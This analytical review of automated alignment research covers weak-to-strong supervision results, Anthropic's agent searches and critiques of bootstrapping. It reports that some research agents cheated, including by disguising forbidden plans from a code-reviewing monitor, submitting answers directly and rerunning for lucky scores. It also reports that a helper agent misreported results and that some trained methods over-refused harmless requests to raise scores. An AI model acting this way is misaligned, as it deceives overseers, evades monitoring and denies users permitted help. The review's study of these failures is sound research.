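The researchers transferred the training procedure, not a trained model. Each testbed has its own teacher, trained on correct labels for that task, and a new student learns from the teacher's labels. The results therefore show that a procedure developed on chat can also work on math, but not whether a student trained to judge chat replies can judge anything else.

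The math score is the best evidence that the agents found a real improvement. Agents that worked directly on math and coding got high scores by counting answers and running code, but a method developed on chat does neither. It could still pick up a pattern by accident. For instance, if programs written by the same language model have similar embeddings, a method that favors labels that fit the embeddings might partly learn which model wrote each program. Some of the 0.47 on coding could come from this.

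The gap between teacher and ceiling can differ between tasks, so a PGR of 0.94 on math and 0.47 on coding doesn't mean that the method helped twice as much on math. If the gap were 10 points on math and 30 on coding, the method would have gained 9.4 points on math and about 14 on coding.

### How much tuning could help

Wen and colleagues allowed themselves to tune a method's settings for the new tasks but not to add or remove components. Some changes could count as either. For example, overlap density ranks labels by a weighted sum of four measures, so setting one weight to zero removes that measure. Methods that show the student two replies in both orders also need a substitute for that step on math and coding, where the student judges one solution at a time. Wen and colleagues don't explain how they handled such cases, how many settings they tried or which scores they used to choose among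 them.

Tuning can raise a score through luck, just as picking the best random seed does. With the same amount of noise, the best of 20 settings would score about 0.09 too high. Better settings also bring real improvements. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a student on chat preferences with a method whose one main setting is the strength of a penalty. Weakening the penalty a hundredfold raised the student's lead over its teacher from 2.6 to 3.6 points. Because PGR divides that lead by a gap of only 5.3 points, it rose from 0.49 to 0.67.

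Effects of this size can't explain a PGR of 0.94 on math, when most baselines score around 0.2. They could explain much of the lead on coding, which is only about 0.24, although the researchers had tuned the baselines too. Tuning against correct answers is also a form of supervision that wouldn't be available in real use.

### Why the second method failed on coding

Wen and colleagues attribute the second method's poor results on code to its heavy reliance on the student's zero-shot predictions, which are much weaker on code than on math.

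Anthropic doesn't name the second of the two methods it tested. It says the two were the highest-scoring methods, which would make the second one contrastive probing plus evolution strategies, which scored 0.93 on chat. But the description fits EM posterior better, because EM posterior starts from the untrained student's answers, while contrastive probing plus evolution strategies starts from the student's internal activations.

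Poor student predictions can make EM posterior harmful, because it estimates the teacher's reliability from how well the teacher's labels fit those predictions. Suppose the teacher is right on 60% of the programs, while the student is confident but no better than chance. The two then agree on half of the programs, as they would if the teacher were guessing, so the method treats the teacher's labels as uninformative and uses the student's predictions instead. The next student trains on labels that are right 50% of the time instead of 60%, and can easily end up worse than the teacher. If the untrained student were right 75% of the time, as it might be on math, using its predictions would improve the labels.

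Researchers can spot this failure immediately in an experiment by checking the test labels, but they would have no such labels in real use. Canavan and colleagues warn that the inadequacy of an unsupervised method "may remain silent until the method fails catastrophically". A lab would need other evidence that the student's unaided judgments were good enough, such as its accuracy on easier problems that people can check.

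### The trial on Claude Sonnet 4

In the production trial, Wen and colleagues ran EM posterior on Anthropic's own training infrastructure, with a dataset of chat replies compared for helpfulness. The best configuration they found improved the result on held-out data by 0.5 points, which was within the noise, and the true gain is probably smaller because they selected the best result. They give no PGR for the trial, so the result isn't directly comparable with the 0.78 that EM posterior scored on the original chat testbed.

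They again trace the problem to the student's own predictions, which they took from the base model's probabilities for "A" and "B" as the next token. On the production data, the two probabilities were too close together to correct the teacher's labels. Suppose a teacher that is right 90% of the time picks B. The posterior for A is 0.10 if the student has no preference, and 0.11 if the student leans slightly toward A, with a prior of 0.52. The label hardly changes, so the method does almost the same thing as plain fine-tuning. On coding, the problem may instead have been confident but wrong predictions that spoiled the labels.

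Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to draw out the model's preferences, and that the method itself has not reached a fundamental limit. They tried only the single-token choice, which gives the model no room to reason. They mention two alternatives that they left untried. The model could write out a comparison before it commits to an answer, or the researchers could measure how probable the model finds each reply as a continuation of the conversation. Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, use a score of the latter kind:

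confidence = σ(ℓ(reply 1) − ℓ(reply 2))

Here ℓ is the average log probability of the reply's tokens, and σ converts the difference into a number between 0 and 1. Averaging prevents a long reply from losing just because it has more tokens.

This explanation is plausible, but single-token margins were good enough in a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, so it is odd that they were too weak in a much more capable one. Perhaps most comparisons in the production dataset are between two good replies, which are harder to tell apart. The trial changed the model, the data and the training infrastructure at once, so it can't show which of them caused the problem. Measuring the Sonnet base model's margins on the original chat data would help to separate the model's effect from the data's.

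### Which method the trial tested

News coverage of this trial followed Anthropic's announcement, which calls the tested method the "most effective" one. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* describes a trial of "the best method" and says the effect vanished. Readers of only these accounts will conclude that a method with a PGR of 0.97 was worthless on a production model.

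The technical report is more likely to be right, because it names the method and gives a diagnosis that matches how EM posterior works. It calls EM posterior only one of the top-performing ideas. If so, the failure is weak evidence about the 0.97 and 0.93 methods, which nobody has reported trying on a production model.

EM posterior depends more directly on the student's unaided answers than the other documented methods do. If it was also the method that failed on coding, that failure would be less surprising. The two failures would have a common cause, and a lab could screen for it by checking the student's predictions before training.

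If the announcement is right, the agents' best method gained almost nothing on the first large model it was tried on, which is a much more damaging result. Anthropic could settle whether the announcement is right by naming the method that scored 0.97.

### The untested middle ground

Wen and colleagues tested the methods on new chat items, on two new tasks and on one very different model. They did not test them on another pair of open models, or with a wider or narrower gap between teacher and student. They warn that ideas found on small models may not work on large ones, and add that agents searching directly on large models might find better ideas.

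The results of older methods depend heavily on the choice of models. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) trained students to judge the sentiment of Amazon reviews. With plain fine-tuning, PGR was 0.11 for a Llama pair, 0.30 for a Qwen pair and 0.50 when the same Qwen teacher had a student twice as large. The confidence loss from the original OpenAI study gave 0.005, 0.18 and 0.48 for the same three pairs. Le and colleagues found a larger difference on HelpSteer3, one of the two datasets that the agents' students trained on. Plain fine-tuning had a PGR of 0.32 with their Llama pair and −0.88 with their Qwen pair.

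Researchers often test new weak-to-strong methods on several pairs of models, because a method that works on only one pair is of little use. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) reports results for three pairs in which teacher and student come from different families, including a teacher with 125 million parameters and a student with 14 billion. Its method, which uses the weak model's confidence, scored 68.2 on average, compared with 66.0 for the best competing method and 65.0 for training on human labels. It beat the competing method in seven of nine comparisons.

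Several of the agents' methods rely on agreement between two Qwen models, which may share mistakes, so testing these methods with a teacher from another model family would be particularly useful. It would show how much any shared mistakes matter. For models of this size, producing a new teacher, new labels and a new ceiling would take only hours of training.

### Outside replications

Outsiders could run these tests with the released code and data, but as of early December 2026 nobody appears to have published a replication of either the agents' search or the individual methods. Other papers, such as *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), cite the study without rerunning it. Forum posts discuss the result but don't seem to include new runs.

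There was also little activity around the code. About three months after the release, it had 279 stars (bookmarks by interested users), according to SourcePulse. There had been no issues or pull requests in the previous 30 days, and the code had last been changed two months earlier. People may have run the code privately, and failed attempts are less likely to be published than successful ones.

The confidence loss shows why outside tests matter. It produced large gains in the OpenAI study but only a statistically insignificant improvement when EleutherAI tried it with different models. The original result may well be correct for the models OpenAI used, but it was a poor predictor of what others would get.

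### When the teacher labels unfamiliar data

In each of Anthropic's three testbeds, the teacher learns from the same kind of data that it later labels. But people who supervise advanced AI may have to judge work unlike anything they were trained on, so Jeon and colleagues trained the teacher on one kind of data and had it label another.

A teacher trained on ordinary photos labelled blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted ones for a student. With plain fine-tuning, the student did worse than its teacher on 11 of 19 kinds of corruption. On three further datasets, where the new images came from other cameras, hospitals or periods, average PGR was only 0.02, compared with about 0.61 when teacher and student both used ordinary photos.

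PGR fell less on chat preferences. When a Qwen teacher trained on helpfulness comparisons labeled harmlessness comparisons, PGR was 0.22, compared with 0.23 for a teacher trained on harmlessness. However, the helpfulness teacher's student had three times as much training data, which may have made the drop smaller.

Jeon and colleagues' own method, RAVEN, raised the 0.22 to 0.59 by using three teachers. The student first trains on items that all the teachers label the same way. It then learns how much weight to give each teacher while it continues to train on the full dataset. The teacher that was most accurate on the new data usually ended up with the most weight, even though the method wasn't given the correct labels. The agents had labels from only one teacher, so they couldn't have used this approach.

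An unfamiliar teacher could reverse the predictions of the 0.93 method, which relies on the teacher to orient its probe. A teacher that is right on 60% of the items is accurate enough to orient a 75%-accurate probe correctly. But if the teacher's accuracy falls to 45%, it agrees with the correctly oriented probe on only 47.5% of the items, so the method flips the probe and its accuracy drops to 25%. Teachers can come close to being this inaccurate. In experiments by Le and colleagues, a Llama teacher trained on HelpSteer3 was right on only 53% of the comparisons in another helpfulness dataset.

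The probe may also work less well when nearly all the data belongs to one class. Canavan and colleagues trained CCS probes, which the 0.93 method builds on, and several alternatives to tell malicious computer commands from safe ones. When 99% or all of the training examples were safe, as they might be in real monitoring, every method that learned from those examples had a ROC AUC of 0.75 or less. Only a probe trained on an unrelated, easy task with correct labels did better, reaching 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Anthropic's coding testbed has equal numbers of correct and incorrect programs, so the transfer results don't cover such imbalanced data.

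Average accuracy may also not show where a student goes wrong. Osooli and colleagues measure the share of a student's errors made with high confidence on items where its teacher is unsure. Nobody has published this figure for the agents' methods. It would be useful for the 0.93 method, whose evolution strategy explicitly rewards confidence.

### When the student faces new preferences

Le and colleagues tested whether a trained student can judge comparisons from datasets it was not trained on. They trained both teacher and student on one preference dataset, then tested the student on others about the same broad subject. They used three datasets on helpfulness and three on harmlessness. In the Llama pair, a 1-billion-parameter model taught one with 8 billion, and in the Qwen pair, a 1.7-billion-parameter model taught one with 8 billion. All results are averages over three random seeds.

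They compared plain fine-tuning and the confidence loss with two newer methods. In SEAM, the student writes rationales that help the teacher choose its labels. ANCHOR, their own proposal, is the method with the penalty mentioned earlier:

loss = loss on the teacher's labels + λ · squared distance from the untrained student's representations

The penalty keeps the student from drifting too far from what it learned in pretraining, and λ sets its strength. Le and colleagues chose λ in one experiment and kept it fixed in all the others, a stricter rule than the one Wen and colleagues followed. These are the accuracies of the Llama models trained on HelpSteer3:

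| Model | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 74.0% | 53.0% | 63.9% |
| Student, plain fine-tuning | 75.7% | 54.4% | 68.7% |
| Student, confidence loss | 71.9% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| Student, SEAM | 58.4% | 62.9% | 70.1% |
| Student, ANCHOR | 77.6% | 61.2% | 71.8% |
| Ceiling, correct HelpSteer3 labels | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |

Scores in the HelpSteer3 column poorly predict those in the other two. With the confidence loss, the student did worse than its teacher on HelpSteer3 but matched the ceiling model on Anthropic Helpful. Plain fine-tuning scored better than the confidence loss on HelpSteer3 but much worse on the other datasets. An agent that saw only HelpSteer3 scores would have chosen plain fine-tuning over the confidence loss. Anthropic's agents were less likely to make this mistake because their chat score included items from RM-Bench and RewardBench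 2, but they tuned their methods to those items as well.

The results are milder than the paper's title, which suggests that gains disappear on new data. With plain fine-tuning, the student matched or beat its teacher in 23 of 24 tests on an unfamiliar dataset, although in five the difference was less than a point. ANCHOR did best overall but also failed once, when a Qwen student trained with it on HelpSteer3 was 2.6 points less accurate than its teacher on Anthropic Helpful.

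Accuracy does fall on new datasets, mostly for reasons that have nothing to do with weak labels. Le and colleagues compared each student with a strong model trained on correct labels from the new dataset, and split the shortfall in two:

shortfall = (ceiling trained on new data − ceiling trained on old data) + (ceiling trained on old data − student)

All three models were tested on the new dataset. Plain fine-tuning fell short by an average of 6.37 points. The change of dataset, which affects even a model trained on correct labels, accounted for 5.22 points, and the weak labels accounted for the other 1.15. ANCHOR reduced the weak-label part to 0.23 points. So a student that does badly on new preferences hasn't necessarily learned badly from its teacher, and better weak-to-strong methods can remove only a small part of the shortfall.

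PGR can obscure these results when the gap between the teacher and the ceiling is small. On PKU-SafeRLHF, one of the harmlessness datasets, the Qwen teacher scored 87.97% and the ceiling was 88.05%. The confidence loss produced a student 1.2 points better than its teacher, a PGR of more than 15. Le and colleagues therefore also report gains in percentage points. Doing the same for the agents' results on math and coding would make them easier to interpret too.

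Good results on several datasets can reflect a bias that the datasets share. In all three helpfulness datasets, people or AI judges preferred the longer reply in 56% to 59% of comparisons. A student that always chose the longer reply would beat guessing on all three and would appear to transfer. In the harmlessness datasets, the longer reply was preferred only 34% to 43% of the time, so the same student would do worse than guessing.

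## Scoring on several benchmarks, and what scores cannot settle

After finding so many shortcuts, Wen and colleagues recommended that agents search on several datasets at once and that researchers then test the resulting methods on new ones. In August 2026, Jiaxin Wen and co-author Jan Hendrik Kirchner applied this advice to a different task with Chen Yueh-Han. The agents in Chen and colleagues' study reduced ten alignment failures in small models, without a weak teacher. They still searched for methods that raised a score, for up to two days per failure, so the study helps to show whether a better-designed score leads to gains that hold up outside the search.

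### A score that requires every benchmark to improve

For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap to a perfect result the training closed:

share closed = (trained model − untrained model) / (1 − untrained model)

This has the same form as PGR but different endpoints. The lower endpoint is the model's own result before training, so a model gets no credit for what it could already do, whereas with PGR an untrained student can score 0.81. The upper endpoint is a perfect score of 1, so nobody has to train a ceiling model, and no method can exceed 1 by beating a poorly trained one. However, the highest achievable score may be below 1 and may differ between benchmarks, so closing 26% of the gap on one benchmark could be harder than closing 80% on another.

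Chen and colleagues used a benchmark only if the untrained model scored below 0.9, because small gaps to a perfect score would make this measure as noisy as PGR. The benchmarks have about 200 test examples on average. On one hallucination benchmark, the untrained model scored 0.577. If training raised this to 0.75 on 200 examples, it would close 0.41 of the gap, with a standard error of about 0.07.

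The agents worked on three to five benchmarks for each failure, and their overall score was the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each benchmark. Suppose one method closes 50% of the gap on each of two benchmarks, while another closes 90% on the first and 10% on the second. Both have an ordinary average of 50%, but the geometric mean is 50% for the first method and √(0.9 × 0.1), or 30%, for the second. A method that makes no improvement on just one benchmark gets an overall score of zero.

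The chat score in the weak-to-strong study also used several datasets, but it pooled their items, so a large gain on one could hide a loss on another.

### Safeguards around the score

The agents had to submit a trained model instead of a list of predictions, and a separate evaluator ran the model on test examples the agents never saw. This prevented agents from working out the answers by other means and submitting them directly, as some of the weak-to-strong agents had done.

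For each failure, one benchmark stayed hidden from the agents throughout the search, because its data belonged to a user account whose files they had no permission to read. This benchmark had to test the same kind of failure in a new setting. For prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions planted in the material it is processing, the hidden benchmark tested models using software tools. For power seeking and privacy, it was an unused part of a benchmark the agents were already working on, which makes it a weaker test.

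Before training, each agent wrote a short paper explaining its method, data and settings. The system froze this paper before any results came in, so the agent could not change its explanation to fit them. A monitor built on Claude Opus 4.8 read the code and blocked methods that used benchmark data or copied the behavior of a stronger model. A second monitor rejected papers that did not match the code.

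Reading the code matters because an agent's own account can be wrong. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), an analysis of 800 research runs, points out that an agent may claim a result its code doesn't produce and that its report may not show this. Frozen write-ups would also have helped readers of the weak-to-strong study, who still don't know which method scored 0.97.

The weakest safeguard was the check for damage to a model's general abilities. The evaluator tested knowledge, grade-school math and instruction following, and rejected a method only if the trained model's confidence interval on one of these tests fell entirely below the untrained model's. With 200 to 300 questions per test, a score had to drop by more than roughly 11 to 13 percentage points for the method to be rejected. Instruction following got worse in all ten winning models, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them,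 and all ten passed. Anthropic's summary overstates the result when it says that the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities".

### Results on the ten failures

Anthropic first released the study as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The arXiv version has a more cautious title, which drops "reliably" and limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures. It also says that the methods "largely" preserved general capability, where the first version left out that qualifier. The first version gives these results for the winning methods:

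| Failure | Gap closed on the search benchmarks | Size of the larger test model |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% | 2× |
| Deception | 82% | 4.5× |
| Prompt injection | 79% | 2× |
| Jailbreaks | 67% | 1.8× |
| Social bias | 60% | 2× |
| Privacy violation | 57% | 3.7× |
| Power seeking | 41% | 4.7× |
| Hallucination | 40% | 2.7× |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | 2× |
| Sycophancy | 26% | 2× |

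On the hidden benchmarks, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model for all ten failures. If the methods had no effect and each comparison were a coin toss, this would happen about once in 1,000 tries. The gains therefore carried over, although this count doesn't measure their size.

For each failure, Chen and colleagues selected the leading method that did best on the hidden benchmark. They then used these methods to train models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and the gains on the hidden benchmark persisted. In four of the ten cases, the larger model also came from a different family, such as Phi instead of Llama. Wen and colleagues tried only one of the agents' weak-to-strong methods on a larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, and found no clear gain.

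Selecting on the hidden benchmark turned it into a validation set, so the cleanest test is Petri, an open-source auditing tool whose grades were not used for selection. In Petri, one AI model invents conversations meant to provoke bad behavior, and another grades the tested model's worst behavior from 1 to 10. The trained models behaved better than the untrained ones for almost every kind of failure and conversation length.

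Chen and colleagues also checked whether a higher search score meant a better audit. For deception and prompt injection, they audited four methods from different points in the ranking (lower grades are better):

| Method audited | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom of the ranking | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
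| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Almost all of the improvement came in the lower half of the ranking. The comparison covers only four methods for each of two failures, which is too few to rule out slow gains in the upper half. But if weak-to-strong methods follow the same pattern, the difference between PGRs of 0.8 and 0.97 might matter little on other tasks, even if it is real.

Much of the useful signal came from the model itself, as it did in the highest-scoring weak-to-strong methods. About three quarters of the proposed methods used the model's own answers as training data. Chen and colleagues also restricted how the agents could train the model on sycophancy. The agents closed only 4.5% of the gap when they were limited to ordinary supervised fine-tuning but could choose any data. They closed 18.7% when they could also train the model toward the predictions of a frozen copy of itself, and 26.4%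 with no restrictions. Each version ran only once, but the differences suggest that the training objective mattered more than the data.

### What happens with only one benchmark

To test whether the mix of benchmarks caused these results, Chen and colleagues gave one team a single prompt-injection benchmark. The team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap there. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, it closed −11.9% and 2.0%, so the model got worse on the first. The ordinary average of the three results is about 20%, while the geometric mean rule gives zero.

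The researchers repeated the experiment on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Three teams of eight agents worked on one benchmark per team, each team on a different one. The median agent's best method closed 69.3%, 24.2% and 79.2% of the gap on the three benchmarks. When they tested each team's winner on benchmarks it had not trained for, the average change was within 0.03 of zero.

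A single benchmark also rewarded models for refusing too much. On HarmBench, which measures compliance with harmful requests, methods that failed a separate check for excessive refusals closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for those that passed. The models that refused most often answered almost no harmless requests.

The same problem came up on larger models. Chen and colleagues ran two week-long searches, each with twelve agents, on models with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters. The agents tried to reduce ten failures at once, as graded by Petri. An ordinary geometric mean would often have been zero because some failures had little room to improve, so the researchers used a different formula:

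score = (failures improved / 10) × geometric mean of the shares closed on those failures

A method that closed half of one gap and improved nothing else would score 5%. The best accepted methods reached 21.6% on the smaller model and 38.7% on the larger one. One rejected method reached 48.0% on the smaller model, but it made the model more likely to refuse harmless requests. Of the 73 rejected candidates in that run, 69 failed the refusal check. Refusing more requests improves most safety measures, so using ten of them would not have prevented this. The researchers had to anticipate the shortcut and measure it separately.

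In a final trial, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best dataset closed 65% of the safety gap measured by Petri, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. This result is more encouraging than the failed trial on Claude Sonnet 4. But the agent was optimizing for these particular audits, while Anthropic's full training also has to address problems the audits don't cover.

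### How much cheating the monitors found

After the searches, Chen and colleagues had Claude models read the records of all 1,601 attempts, including the agents' written reasoning. They confirmed cheating in 39, or 2.4%. Most were reruns aimed at getting a higher score by chance. In ten, agents imitated a benchmark's format in their training data, and in eight, they tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the monitor that approved their code. Some attempts involved more than one of these. None of the cheating attempts became a reported winner.

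The 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitors caught. An agent that kept its intentions out of its written reasoning would have been harder to detect. Opus 4.8 also both did the research and reviewed suspicious cases, so the researcher and reviewer may have the same blind spots. Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that it caught most of the cheating but warns that this may not hold for future models. With about 160 attempts per failure, even a 2.4% rate amounts to roughly four cases of cheating in each search.

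### What this means for weak-to-strong search

The August study is good evidence that agents can find methods that work outside the benchmarks they search on, if the score covers enough of the problem. It is only indirect evidence about weak-to-strong search, because Chen and colleagues' agents knew which behavior they wanted and could write rules to build suitable training examples. Weak-to-strong supervision is difficult because the correct labels are missing.

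The same scoring could apply to PGR. The best weak-to-strong method scored 0.97 on chat, 0.94 on math and 0.47 on coding, for a geometric mean of about 0.75. The method that made coding worse would score zero. If agents had optimized this combined score from the start, they might have found methods that worked better on coding. They might also have used the math and coding shortcuts, so the researchers would have needed code review and a fourth, hidden task. As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a rerun of the weak-to-strong search with this scoring.

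### Is evaluation the bottleneck?

If agents can supply the ideas, as Wen and colleagues argue, the bottleneck in alignment research becomes building evaluations that agents can improve on without overfitting. Agents might eventually build these too, but so far they seem to need help. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) had an agent at Meta create benchmarks for other research agents. The benchmark it made without human direction was too easy, with Claude Opus 5 scoring 98.0. When people gave the agent detailed instructions and selected source material, it made one on which Opus 5 scored 65.9. On a second topic, replacing a one-sentence brief with detailed instructions lowered the score only from 90.7 to 84.4. The unaided result comes from a single run of ten tasks, so it is only a rough guide to how much people contribute.

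But much alignment research has no obvious score. Anthropic proposes using progress on weak-to-strong supervision to help automate this research too. Suppose a lab wants agents to judge whether a research project is well planned. People can label some examples, but they will make mistakes. The lab trains a strong model on these labels with a weak-to-strong method that has worked on many tasks with known answers. If the method works here too, the model will judge projects better than the people who labeled the examples. The lab can then use its judgments to score other agents.

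The argument depends on a method still working where nobody can calculate its PGR. The transfer results don't yet support that, since the best method recovered less than half the gap on coding and the trial on Sonnet 4 found no clear gain. Anthropic says that bootstrapping would become possible with much better methods, and that the current results don't make its models general-purpose alignment scientists.

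### Errors that nobody notices

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute doubt that this plan would be safe even if the agents weren't trying to sabotage it. They are most concerned about tasks that have no clear criteria and on which human judgment is systematically wrong, such as deciding what an experiment on a small, safe model can show about a future, more dangerous one.

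Agents trained on human approval of such work learn to avoid the mistakes that people notice, but not the ones that people miss. Some of the missed mistakes may be unlike those humans make. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model that it is being tested for scheming, the covert pursuit of a hidden goal.

Correct studies can also lead to a false conclusion when people combine them. Suppose a lab has ten studies, each with a 20% chance of missing a dangerous model. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on the same assumption, and there is a 5% chance that it is false and makes every study miss the model, the chance is at least 5%. Agents with the same training are especially likely to make the same assumptions.

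Chen and colleagues reply that their task is comparatively safe to automate, because benchmarks chosen in advance decide whether a fix works. The first version of their study put this more strongly: "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human". But fallible people still choose the benchmarks, and the experiments with a single benchmark show how misleading a poor choice can be. Broader audits can miss serious problems too. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), Anthropic's automated evaluations missed severe misalignment in a version of a model that was strongly inclined to join a simulated cyberattack.

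Carlsmith (2025) gives a more optimistic reply in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*. He argues that much alignment research consists of experiments, which people can evaluate about as well as they evaluate other science. Automating the experiments could then help automate the conceptual work, which he agrees is harder to judge. Bowkis and colleagues answer that science corrects its errors as later experiments expose them, but that an overconfident safety assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds the mistake.

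They raise a similar objection to bootstrapping. A lab can train a model on easier tasks and hope the skill carries over to harder ones, but it can't confirm this without a way to grade the harder tasks. Breaking a hard task into easier parts helps only if people can judge the parts and combine the answers correctly.

The best response to this objection uses experiments that Bowkis and colleagues themselves propose, on tasks that experts can grade but non-experts can't. Weak-to-strong researchers could take their labels from the non-experts and calculate PGR from the experts' answers. This would replace a small model's errors with human errors, which the method must eventually handle. It would not cover tasks that even experts can't grade, but success would make bootstrapping considerably more believable.

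Researchers can also measure how often reviewers miss mistakes by planting some. In *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), researchers insert 36 errors into an agent-written paper and give reviewers, some of them helped by AI auditors, up to an hour to find them. This design covers only the kinds of errors that someone thought to plant.

### Agents on open-ended questions

The case studies in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, a paper dated August 2026, looked at research that has no score to improve. The researchers gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data that no longer resemble its training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model usage and additional computing power to produce a paper worthy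 of a leading conference. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results.

They gave the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, fixed broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and the authors found the agents' initial hypotheses reasonable. But the agents gave up on them after small, weak tests. One agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five hours. When AI reviewers criticized the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats instead of trying a new approach. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

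The researchers repeated one of the studies with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software and saw most of the same failures. But two questions are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they might have preferred their own approach to the problem. Some of the lead researchers were known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly, as they acknowledge. Stronger models have come out since, so the results may understate what agents can do now.

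The results can support both sides. The failures fit Anthropic's view that agents do best when people supply a good score. But the AI reviewers identified many of the faults that human experts considered most serious, so models may be better at judging research than at doing it. If so, their judgments could help train better research agents. However, the agents' built-in reviewer never accepted a draft, while one outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early versions. Because both papers were bad, the study can't show whether the stricter reviewer would accept a good one.

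Bowkis and colleagues say the case studies confirm that success on scored tasks doesn't guarantee sound judgment on open-ended ones. The graders easily saw what was wrong, so the case studies are not examples of undetected error. The researchers also found no significant reward hacking, and the main agents caught all five cases in which a helper agent had made up or misreported results. But the graders had spent months on the same questions, and reviewers at a lab that used agents to study unsolved problems would not have that advantage.
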